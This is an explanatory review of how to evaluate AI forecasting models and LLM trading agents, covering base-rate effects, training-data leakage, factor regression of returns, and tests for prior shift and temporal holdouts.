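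Some ForecastBench questions ask whether a company's share price will be higher on a later date. Historically, 58% of these have resolved yes. Among 20 such questions from October 26, 2025, only 20% did, and among 20 from two weeks later, 45% did. A result as low as 20% would have been extremely unlikely if the stocks had moved independently, but stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the yes-rate depends heavily on the market as a whole. Forecasting 58% for the October questions would have earned a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50%.

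Mantic's training questions begin three months before the 2024 US election and end in the first year of the new administration. Many of the answers probably depended on who won. The model may have learned how often this administration does what it announces, which would help in the test quarter but might not under another government.

Training on related events can also give the model answers to later questions. If it trains on a question about who won an election and then on one about the primaries, the first answer reveals much of the second. Putting the questions in chronological order prevents this, but the model then reaches each question having learned from everything up to shortly before it. Paleka and colleagues argue that it therefore practices only short-range forecasting.

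### Questions without a yes or no

The best evidence that training teaches a model more than how often the answer is yes comes from open-ended questions, which have no yes-or-no answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. A model had to name an answer and state how confident it was. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions resolved up to April 2025 and tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, generated from different news outlets.

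The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, gave more correct answers than before training, and its confidence was better calibrated. On a score that combines the two, it beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b. A change in confidence alone cannot explain the gain in accuracy, because it would not help the model name more of the right people. Some of the gain may come from facts about recent events that the model picked up in training, which would be useful for the following months but would gradually become outdated.

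Open-ended questions have something like a base rate, namely how often the model's best guess is right. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost zero confidence in about 40% of cases, because guesses on hard questions seldom earned much reward. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this share to about 4%.

Calibration also improved on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and two sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. This is evidence against a narrow base-rate explanation, because if the model had only memorized how often it was right about the news, that rate should not have matched its accuracy on all three tests. But the model may have been overconfident on all subjects before training, and training may have made it more cautious in general.

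However, training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final version also trained on 2,000 of those. If open-ended training had taught a general ability to forecast, some of it should have carried over. Part of what models gain from yes-or-no questions therefore seems to be specific to such questions, and the share that resolve yes is an obvious candidate.

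More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text before Chandak and colleagues edited them. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, reports that training on unfiltered questions made the model worse because it learned shortcuts that did not work on the test.

### A model that does its own searches

Turtel's team and Mantic each gave the model evidence collected in advance. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let a model search the web during training, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. They trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions without showing it the market price, and tested it on 265 later questions.

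After training, the number of searches the model attempted per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Afifi and colleagues conclude that it learned to handle evidence with more discipline, in particular by searching less often after a failed search.

The scores give little evidence that the forecasts improved because the model used evidence better. In a separate run without search, the calibration error fell by about as much, from 0.170 to 0.103. With search, the trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had left out those with a market price below 10% or above 90%, but the market price still scored 0.189.

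In one published example, the trained model used evidence but was also influenced by an outdated expectation. It had to forecast, as of June 11, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. It started at 15% because of Trump's first-term policy. It then searched for his 2024 campaign positions as if the election had not yet taken place, and lowered its forecast to 8%.

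Then a search returned an April 2026 article about negotiations between the two countries, and the forecast jumped to 75%. The model compared the article with the exact terms of the question, which required Trump to attend in person, and lowered its forecast to 20%. The question resolved no. The final forecast was reasonable, but the model had started with information that was about two years old, and it changed its forecast because of a single search result.

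### Live forecasts

Forecasts made before the event test a model in a period it could not have trained on. In the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, Mantic's system beat most of the professional forecasters and the combined forecast of the site's users. The system used general-purpose models without any training on resolved questions, so its success shows that language models can forecast new events well but is not evidence about what training on outcomes adds.

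Less live evidence exists for models trained to forecast. Lightning Rod Labs, where Turtel works, submitted Foresight-32B to ForecastBench in November 2025. The system appears to use the same kind of training. Murphy compared its forecasts with the reference of market prices and usual rates. Foresight-32B had a worse Brier score than the reference on the database questions (about 0.180 against 0.161) and did about equally well on questions with a market price. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the system may be as good as the reference, but there is no sign that it is better. The comparison also covers only one date, which makes it a small test, especially when the answers are related.

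### What the published scores separate

To find out how much of a gain comes from base rates, researchers can split the Brier score into its three parts before and after training. Among these studies, only Li and colleagues report the full split, and they did not train the models themselves. For Claude Opus, they give these figures:

| | Questions up to the end of 2024 | Questions from the end of June 2025 |
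|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

In the later period, the model was worse at distinguishing questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no, but its score improved because the questions were easier and its calibration was better. Its skill relative to each period's yes-rate was about the same, at 11% and 10%.

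This is also the only one of these comparisons that reports scores for two periods and lets a reader work out both yes-rates, but it is a weak test of what happens when the rate changes. The earlier events fell within the model's training data, so some of the resolution may come from memory. And the yes-rate fell by only about six points, so a forecaster who kept using the old rate would have scored 0.003 worse.

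The studies that trained models on yes-or-no questions provide less information. Both papers by Turtel and colleagues rightly use test questions from after the training period, but they don't give the yes-rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the rate changed. Mantic gives the rate for one quarter and tests on the next, but both quarters are within the training period. Afifi and colleagues also test on later questions and give no yes-rates, but they released a record of every forecast in their evaluations. Anyone could use it to calculate the average forecast before and after training, compare both with the yes-rate, and split the scores.

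## Language models as trading agents

A trading agent is a program that puts prices, news and its current holdings into a prompt, asks a language model what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. Developers usually judge these agents by their returns in a backtest, and many report beating the market. A good return can come from picking good stocks, but also from events the model memorized in training, from holding stocks while the market rose, or from luck.

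These sources of return overlap. An agent that buys a stock because its model memorized that the price doubled will look like a good stock picker, and one that sells before a crash its model memorized will seem to have good timing. Researchers therefore have to account for memorization before they can interpret the rest of the return.

### Returns before and after the training cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. Their total returns were 50 to 72% lower in the period after the cutoff, and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62% lower. A stronger market in 2021 cannot explain the drop, because the market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and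 13.4%.

Memory would explain this drop, but there are other possible explanations. Different kinds of stocks can do well in two half-years with the same market return, and a Sharpe ratio measured over six months is very imprecise. All five agents used the same model in the same two periods, so their declines are not five independent results. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 papers, makes the general point that market conditions also change between the two periods, so a fall in performance alone is not enough to establish memorization.

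Li and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs on 30 dates for each of ten large stocks, all between January 2022 and June 2023, before the cutoff. They changed or removed important news, replaced prices with averages or random walks, and altered other indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, which suggests the agents were not relying much on the inputs. But an agent may also repeat an answer because it gives that answer most of the time. If it answers "buy" in 80% of cases and "sell" in the rest, two unrelated answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would show how much of the agreement comes from memory.

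The models had memorized a lot of market history. On 2,000 questions about markets in the same 18 months, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 averaged 85% on prices and 93% on how stocks had reacted to events. An answer within 1% of the true price earned full marks.

In another experiment, the researchers created such memories deliberately. They trained two small models further on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% of its previous level. If the first model's accuracy there had also started at about 52%, it ended at about 41%, which is worse than tossing a coin when there are two possible answers. Such a model would have memorized outcomes and also learned patterns that were misleading outside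 its training data.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to use only what people knew at the time, but this only partly worked when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Of the questions, 201 resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 after all of them. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them.

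The older questions were not much easier than the newer ones. Early forecasts by Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. Even with the instruction, the gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length before answering. In a version of the test that asked for written reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations did not refer to later events, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

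A comparison of two models also suggests that models forecast better when they can remember the outcomes. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower scores are better). On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against 0.23.

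Researchers can also hide company names and dates. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which neither masking nor instructions stopped models from recalling economic and financial figures. Masking seems to work better when the prompt contains no text that could identify the company. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-Fin, a benchmark that gives models only the prices and trading volumes of Chinese stocks, under made-up names and dates. When ten models tried to identify the stocks, the best model's five guesses included the right stock in 10% of cases. No model identified both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

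### Measuring what memory adds to a score

Researchers who cannot remove a model's memories can try to measure their effect. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* asks the model which way each outcome went, to estimate how likely the model is to remember it. It then uses a regression to test whether the model's forecasts are more informative in the cases the model probably remembers, which would mean that memory is contributing to the score.

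A more common check for leakage compares scores before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that this check can raise false alarms. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by about 0.04 to 0.06 in Brier score after adjusting for the accuracy of human forecasters. A model's training data contains more of the background to events shortly after its cutoff than to later ones, so its forecasts get worse with time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

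A jump in errors at a model's training cutoff suggests leakage, because memory of outcomes ends there, whereas background knowledge should become outdated gradually. This test requires a reliable cutoff date, which developers do not always provide.

Another way to estimate leakage is to compare the model with a control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.21 on later ones, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.21. The model's score worsened by 0.06 and the control's by 0.02, so the estimated effect of leakage is the difference, 0.04. The model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. This is correct only if both models' scores would have worsened by the same amount without leakage.

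Even a partial memory can improve a score considerably. Suppose leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the actual outcome. The error shrinks to 1 − w of its original size, so

share of squared error removed = 1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, reduces the squared error by three quarters, to 0.09.

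To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same articles about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. The jump at the artificial cutoff gave an estimate of 0.052 for the effect of leakage, about twice the true average of 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the outcomes in the articles were "no", so the copy that saw them also learned to expect "no" more often. This barely hurt its forecasts on the earlier questions but made its later ones worse, so the base rate of the training data enlarged a jump that was meant to measure only memory.

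Zhang and Stadie tested commercial models on forecasting questions and found a clear sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5, with a jump of 0.078. Their other tests could easily have missed effects of 0.05 or more.

### How factor regression works

Even an agent with no memory of the period can earn a good return just by holding stocks while they rise. Factor regression estimates how much of a return comes from such exposure. The simplest version fits a line to the agent's daily returns:

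agent's return − risk-free rate = α + β × (market return − risk-free rate) + noise

Beta (β) measures how much the agent's portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%. An agent that keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash has a beta of 0.5. If the market beats the risk-free rate by 20 percentage points in a year, this agent will beat the risk-free rate by about 10 points without any skill. Alpha (α) is the average return left over, which may reflect stock selection, luck or remembered outcomes.

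Many researchers add factors for investing styles, such as favoring small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Suppose the market beats the risk-free rate by 12 points, and growth companies beat the market by 10. An agent with a beta of 0.8 and a growth exposure of 0.5 should beat the risk-free rate by 0.8 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 14.6 points. If it beats the risk-free rate by 15 points, it is 3 points ahead of the market, but its alpha is only 0.4. The return expected from exposure is like a reference forecast, and alpha is like skill measured against that forecast.

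### A rally, a bear market and a crash

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, applied this method to 91 runs of six models on a new benchmark, rta-bench-1. The agents could trade 56 large US stocks once every five trading days, in three periods. Wang hid the names and dates in about half of the runs, and the table shows each model's average returns in those runs.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Lowest to highest model average | Average share of money in stocks |
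|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally, to November 11 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 bear market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

In 2022, all six models had less than half of their money in stocks. They all lost less than the index or made a little money, which could pass for skill. No run in any period had a statistically significant alpha after accounting for exposure to the market, company size, growth and momentum. Wang also compared the sizes of the parts of each return, whether gains or losses, and exposure made up 78% of the total in the median run.

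A single run is a weak test of skill because the standard error of its alpha is about 7 percentage points a year. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would usually go undetected. Averaging all 91 runs gives a more precise estimate of −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so there was no sign of a general ability to pick stocks.

The individual trades gave a similar result. Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Without skill, a run's trades should on average rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the actual average was the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, where chance alone would put four or five in each group.

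The agents tended to buy stocks with good news, but the news had almost no relation to returns over the following week. Two models earned about as much without headlines as with them. A backtest can overstate the value of news if it gets the timing wrong. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, a simple rule that traded on company results could use evening news to trade at that afternoon's closing price, and it earned 0.32% per trade. When the rule had to wait until the next market opening, it lost 0.07% per trade.

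Wang also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had memorized past stock moves by asking it, without providing any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, not clearly different from zero. Yet the model did not seem to use what it had memorized, because its forecasts were no better when the prompt included the real names.

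GPT-5.6 Luna held more stock when it was shown real names and dates. Its average beta rose from 0.30 to 0.71 in 2020 and from 0.29 to 0.56 in 2022. Its average return rose from 0.9% to 14.4% in 2020 but fell from −3.7% to −9.7% in 2022. A model that used its memory of 2022 should have held less stock that year, so the improvement in 2020 does not by itself show that the model was using memory.

Prompts can have similar effects. In a smaller study, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash. This raised its return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020. A developer who tested the prompt only on the 2022 bear market would have concluded that it improved the agent.

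### What different seeds mean for rankings

Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in random seed, ended with returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The average returns of the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

If runs vary according to a normal distribution, an average gap of 5.2 points between runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. With one run each, the best and worst of six equally good models would differ by about 12 points on average. Wang reduced this noise for some models by averaging several runs, but the top result in 2026, 8.1%, came from a single run of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six runs of GPT-5.6 Luna in the same period returned between 1.5% and 16.1%. If two models' true averages differed by three points, each model would need about 19 runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

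More runs reduce only the effect of the random seed. All the runs trade the same market in the same year, so a style that made money that year will help every run that followed it. Trying many prompts and reporting the best one adds the same selection bias as any search over backtests.

### Twenty years of US stocks

Longer histories help to separate an agent's ability from the conditions of one period. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a framework called FINSABER for this purpose in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* They tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on US stocks between 2004 and 2024, including companies that later disappeared from the market. They averaged the Sharpe ratios by type of year:

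| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

In the remaining "sideways" years, buying and holding had a ratio of 0.48, and FinAgent's was slightly above zero. The researchers conclude that the agents were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell. The evidence that they were too aggressive is thin because it seems to come from only one year, 2008. A bear year required a loss of at least 20%, and 2022 fell just short.

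Neither agent had a significant alpha. FinAgent's was 6.6% a year when it traded recent winners, but the regression controlled only for the market, so any extra return that recent winners earn in general would count as alpha. Most of the test period came before the models' training cutoffs, so memory could have helped the agents. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that this makes the agents' poor results more convincing.

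### Ten models on Chinese stocks

KTD-Fin tested larger models, with names and dates hidden, from January 2024 to April 2026. China's CSI 300 index rose 37% in that time, and five of the ten models beat it. Zhu and colleagues divided each model's return into a part common to all stocks, a part from nine style factors, and a part from stock selection. Four of the ten models illustrate the range, in percentage points:

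| Model | Total | Selection | Style | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

These totals are averages over several runs and differ from the compounded returns that determined the ranking. GPT-5.5 ranked second by compounded return but sixth by selection. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fourth by compounded return but first by selection, and was the only model whose selection did not lose money.

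Every model gained at least 11 points from style. As a group, the models favored volatile stocks whose prices had recently risen during the trading day. A portfolio that favored such stocks could lose money in another period. In Wang's runs, avoiding growth stocks reduced losses in 2022 but earned little in 2026.

### Why a clean test in one rising market is not enough

Testing an agent only on months after its model's cutoff removes remembered outcomes, but the agent still benefits from a rising market. Suppose an agent with no skill holds risky stocks with a beta of 1.3. If the market returns 20 points more than the risk-free rate, the agent returns 26 points more than that rate, so it outperforms the market by 6 points without any leakage. Running it again with other seeds would give much the same result. If the market then returns 20 points less than the risk-free rate, the agent returns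 26 points less.

A factor regression on the 2026 rally would reveal this agent's lack of skill, but data from a rising market cannot show how an agent will change its exposure when prices fall. In the 2020 crash, Wang's agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had only 42%.

Avoiding leakage and covering several market regimes in the same test is hard, because a new model has little history after its cutoff. In rta-bench-1, the bear market and the crash both came before every model's cutoff, so only the rally could provide clean results. Xu and colleagues found that none of the 18 papers they reviewed fully documented which test periods the models might remember, and only four reported separate results for different regimes. Of ten papers that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had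 no continuous test of a year or more.

### Limits of the evidence

These studies are stronger evidence that returns shouldn't be treated as skill than that language models can't pick stocks. Wang tested small and mid-size models, which made each decision in a single call without research tools. *Profit Mirage* and FINSABER relied mainly on GPT-4o and its smaller version, both far behind current models. KTD-Fin included more capable models but gave them no news or company accounts. A stronger model that can do its own research might perform better.

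The choice of stocks affects the results too. Investors follow the largest US companies closely, so agents may have more room to profit from news about small ones. Wang also chose the 56 companies from today's largest, which made it too easy to profit in the older periods. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, more than twice the index's return.

At the standard error in Wang's runs, an agent with a true alpha of 5% a year would also need about eight years of results for that alpha to reach twice its standard error. No current model has eight years of market history after its training cutoff.

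## Tests that can be run before conditions change

Developers can test how much a model depends on the conditions of its training period before those conditions change. The easiest tests to run need only a list of past forecasts and outcomes, while the hardest require a simulated world. Drift detectors can't do this because they need data from after a change, and neither can the deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects only for luck in choosing among strategies.

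### Stronger baselines

Developers should start by scoring a constant forecast of the base rate, once with the rate from the training data and once with the test set's own rate. A model should at least beat the training-rate score, because a forecaster could have known that rate at the time. If the two scores differ a lot, the rate changed between training and testing.

The next baseline gives each case the usual rate for its topic and period. Hamill and Juras, whose two islands showed how pooling groups creates false skill, score this reference separately in each group and average the results:

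reference score = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × b(1 − b)

Here b is the group's own base rate. In the earlier example of two equally common topics with yes-rates of 5% and 45%, the reference score is 0.1475, compared with 0.1875 for the pooled rate of 25%. A model that scores 0.15 beats the pooled rate but does slightly worse than someone who knows only the two topics' rates. This baseline is unreliable for very small groups. With 20 cases, the reference score will be about 5% too good on average if developers estimate the rate from the same cases they score it on, and about 5% too bad if they estimate it from 20 earlier cases.

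Neither baseline accounts for clues in the wording of individual questions. To measure those, developers can remove the case-specific evidence and see how much of the score remains. Paleka and colleagues did this for questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions without any news and tested it on later questions. On questions with four possible answers, where guessing gets 25% right, it was right up to 80% of the time. When they generated new questions with a better model and better prompts, the small model was still right 55% of the time. They also tested yes-or-no questions from two forecasting sites, balancing the answers so that guessing would get 50%, and it got 55% right on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

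A model that still scores well when the evidence is removed from its prompt may be using base rates, the wording of the questions or its memory of the outcomes. If the score falls, the model was using the evidence, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the forecasting model EF-8B named the right answer 86 to 94% of the time when that answer appeared in the news in its prompt, and only 26 to 33% when it did not. The two ranges come from different questions, and an event may be nearly decided by the time its outcome appears in the news. Testing the same questions with and without the news would give a cleaner comparison.

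Removing evidence also makes the prompt unlike those the model usually gets, which could worsen its forecasts for unrelated reasons. Shuffling avoids this by giving each question another question's evidence. Developers can shuffle first across the whole test set, then only among questions on the same topic from the same month. The second shuffle preserves what the evidence shows about the topic and period, so any loss of accuracy that remains comes from losing evidence about the individual case.

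There is an even cheaper version that shuffles the finished forecasts rather than the evidence. On average, the result follows from an exact formula:

score of shuffled forecasts = score of the original forecasts + 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The covariance is positive when cases with higher forecasts have more events. In the clinic example from the first section, the model scores 0.080, its shuffled forecasts score 0.100, and the base rate scores 0.090. Shuffled forecasts do worse than the base rate because they still vary from patient to patient, but this variation is unrelated to the patients' outcomes. The gap between original and shuffled forecasts therefore overstates the model's skill. Here the gap is 0.020, twice the model's 0.010 improvement over the base rate.

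The same arithmetic can show where a gain from training comes from. Suppose a model's forecasts average 40% with a standard deviation of 25 points, 20% of questions resolve yes, and the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.2. Its Brier score is 0.223. If training only moves the average to 25% and shrinks the standard deviation to 15 points, the score improves to 0.161, even though the correlation is still 0.2. Forecasting 20% every time would score slightly better, at 0.160. If developers published the correlation before and after training, preferably within topics, readers could see whether the model had become better at distinguishing questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no.

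These comparisons cover only the test period. A model that passes them is using evidence about individual cases, but that evidence could later stop indicating the same outcomes, as the clinic's warning sign does under concept drift.

### Changing the yes-rate

A developer can imitate a change in the base rate by changing the mix of outcomes in the test set. Suppose the set contains 200 questions that resolved yes and 800 that resolved no. Keeping all the no cases and a random 89 of the yes cases gives a yes-rate of 10%. Keeping all the yes cases and a random 300 of the no cases gives 40%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) repeats such draws 50 times for each degree of shift, sampling without replacement. Sampling with replacement can cause problems when one outcome is rare, because the same few cases appear repeatedly.

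For the Brier score, nobody actually needs to draw samples:

score at yes-rate b = b × average squared error on yes cases + (1 − b) × average squared error on no cases

The table shows this for a hypothetical model trained at a yes-rate of 20%. The model relies on one clue, which appears in 60% of yes cases and 15% of no cases. It forecasts 50% when the clue is present and 10.5% when it is absent, and both forecasts are exactly right at the training rate. The last column shows the model's score after a correction for the new base rate.

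| Yes-rate of the test set | Average forecast | Model's Brier score | Score of the current base rate | Model's score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 0.132 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| 40% | 23.6% | 0.216 | 0.240 | 0.187 |

The yes-rate quadruples from the first row to the last, but the average forecast rises by only about five points. When the yes-rate is 10%, the model loses nearly all of its skill, although the clue is still just as informative. The raw score is best in that row because rare events are easier to forecast. Developers should therefore watch the gap between the average forecast and the yes-rate rather than the raw score.

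*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible predictor has a gap after a prior shift, so a gap does not mean that someone built the model badly. For medical images, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration errors grew with the size of the shift. The test measures how much a user would lose if the rate changed and nobody corrected for it. If the correction does not restore calibration, the model also has some other fault.

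*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose model sorts customer messages and passes a message to a human whenever the model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after a service outage four in ten are. A confidence of 90% may no longer correspond to the same accuracy as before.

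One test of how much changing base rates affects calibration compared Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for any list of options without training on the task, with a classifier trained on labeled examples. Five public datasets were resampled to 50 different sets of rates. Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the classifier's on only one dataset, sentences about finance, where the difference was 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, the difference was at most one point on any dataset. On some datasets, Jev's calibration error before any shift was much larger than these differences, at 9.5 points for financial sentences and 27.9 for hate speech. For this model, the rates it started with were probably a bigger problem than later changes in them.

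Iqbal and colleagues also estimate the base rate a model has absorbed, which they call its implicit prior, by averaging its forecasts over a set of typical cases. This method requires no outcomes, so a developer can use it on a language model whose training data is secret. On financial sentences and hate speech, the models' implicit priors were far from the true rates. A match would not prove that the individual forecasts were right, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

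As Flores and colleagues note, reweighting cases by outcome leaves the cases within each outcome unchanged, so resampling can simulate only a pure prior shift, however many draws are made. That assumption fits diseases, which produce symptoms, better than it fits weather, where today's conditions produce tomorrow's rain. In a year when central banks cut interest rates more often, the meetings without a cut would probably look different too. A model that uses news articles might also detect the new regime and adjust, but a resampled test gives it the same articles as before.

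### Holding out whole periods

Real periods differ in more ways than their base rates, so the next test trains a model on some periods and scores it on others. The usual alternative, a random split, puts cases from every period into both the training and test data. *Aeolus* (2025) compared the two for models that predict flight delays. The area under the ROC curve was 0.057 higher on average with random splits than with splits by time. One simple neural network scored 0.645 with a random split and 0.600 with a split by time. Since 0.5 is chance, almost a third of that model's apparent skill depended on training with flights from the test period.

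*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to six tasks. It trained models on earlier years and compared their performance on held-out cases from those years and on cases from later years. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for hospital deaths, where it shows the area under the ROC curve times 100. Higher is better for both measures.

| Task | Same years as training | Later years, average | Later years, worst period |
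|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of students in yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 63.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 46.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 59.5 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 65.8 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Field of a scientific paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 |

The researchers tried 13 training methods, including several meant to make models robust to such changes, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. The benchmark does not measure how common these declines are, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with substantial declines. They also required the changes to be gradual, so the results provide little evidence about sudden changes such as a housing crash.

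The yearbook task shows why testing only on the latest period can mislead. Models trained on photos from before 1970 did better on the early 1990s than on the early 1980s, perhaps because hairstyles had again become more like the older ones. A developer who held out only the 1990s would have underestimated the possible decline. It is better to choose test periods that differ widely, such as the years with the highest and lowest default rates, and to report the worst result as well as the average.

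*Drift Happens* (2026) trains models on data up to each point in time and tests them on every earlier and later period, which gives a grid of scores. It holds out 30% of each period's cases for testing, so scores on past periods also come from unseen cases. The study of mortgages from 2004 to 2016 used a similar grid.

A model may score worse on a later period because the later data is noisier, as *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out. Noisier data would lower any model's score, even if the model had adapted perfectly. A control model like the one in the experiments with news text can test for this.

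Holding out a period from the middle of the data tests whether the relations a model learned hold under other conditions. Unlike holding out the end, it doesn't show how the model would have done at the time, because the model has also trained on what came afterwards. This test is rarely possible for language models, because their general training data covers the held-out years. The usable period at the end is also shrinking. Paleka and colleagues note that training cutoffs have moved closer to release dates while developers replace models faster.

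One recommendation for testing forecasters is to use several separate backtest periods and to move the forecast date along with the outcome date. Otherwise a single event, such as the 2024 US election, can affect the answers in every period. Thomas and colleagues recommend using the latest score to predict the next one. That score is a good guide if change stays gradual, but it is also the one most likely to have been measured under the conditions that are about to change.

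### Counting periods as well as cases

A test with thousands of questions can seem very precise even if they all come from one period. Suppose that each question's score is the sum of a long-run average, a shock common to all questions in its period, and noise of its own. The shocks have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. With T periods and N questions in total, divided equally, the noise averages out over N questions, but the shocks average out over only T periods. The standard error of the mean score is therefore

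standard error = √(τ²/T + σ²/N)

A researcher with 1,265 questions, as in the Polymarket test of 2025, and a σ of 0.3 would normally report 0.3/√1,265, or 0.008. If the period effect τ is 0.03, the true figures are much larger:

| Periods | Questions in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,265 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 12,650 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 1,265 | 0.017 |
| 12 | 1,265 | 0.012 |

If all 1,265 questions come from one period, they provide about as much information on the long-run average as 93 independent questions would. Using ten times as many questions from that period hardly reduces the error, but spreading the original 1,265 over four periods nearly halves it. A period effect of 0.03 is not extreme, since a rise in the yes-rate from 20% to 25% would worsen the score of a forecaster who always predicts the exact current yes-rate by almost that much.

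Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction from the social sciences for questions that come in groups. It adds up the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of questions in the same group:

corrected error² = ordinary error² + (1/N²) × sum over pairs within groups of (score of i − mean) × (score of j − mean)

The sum counts each pair in both orders. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Developers can treat each month or quarter as a group, as Miller treated each passage.

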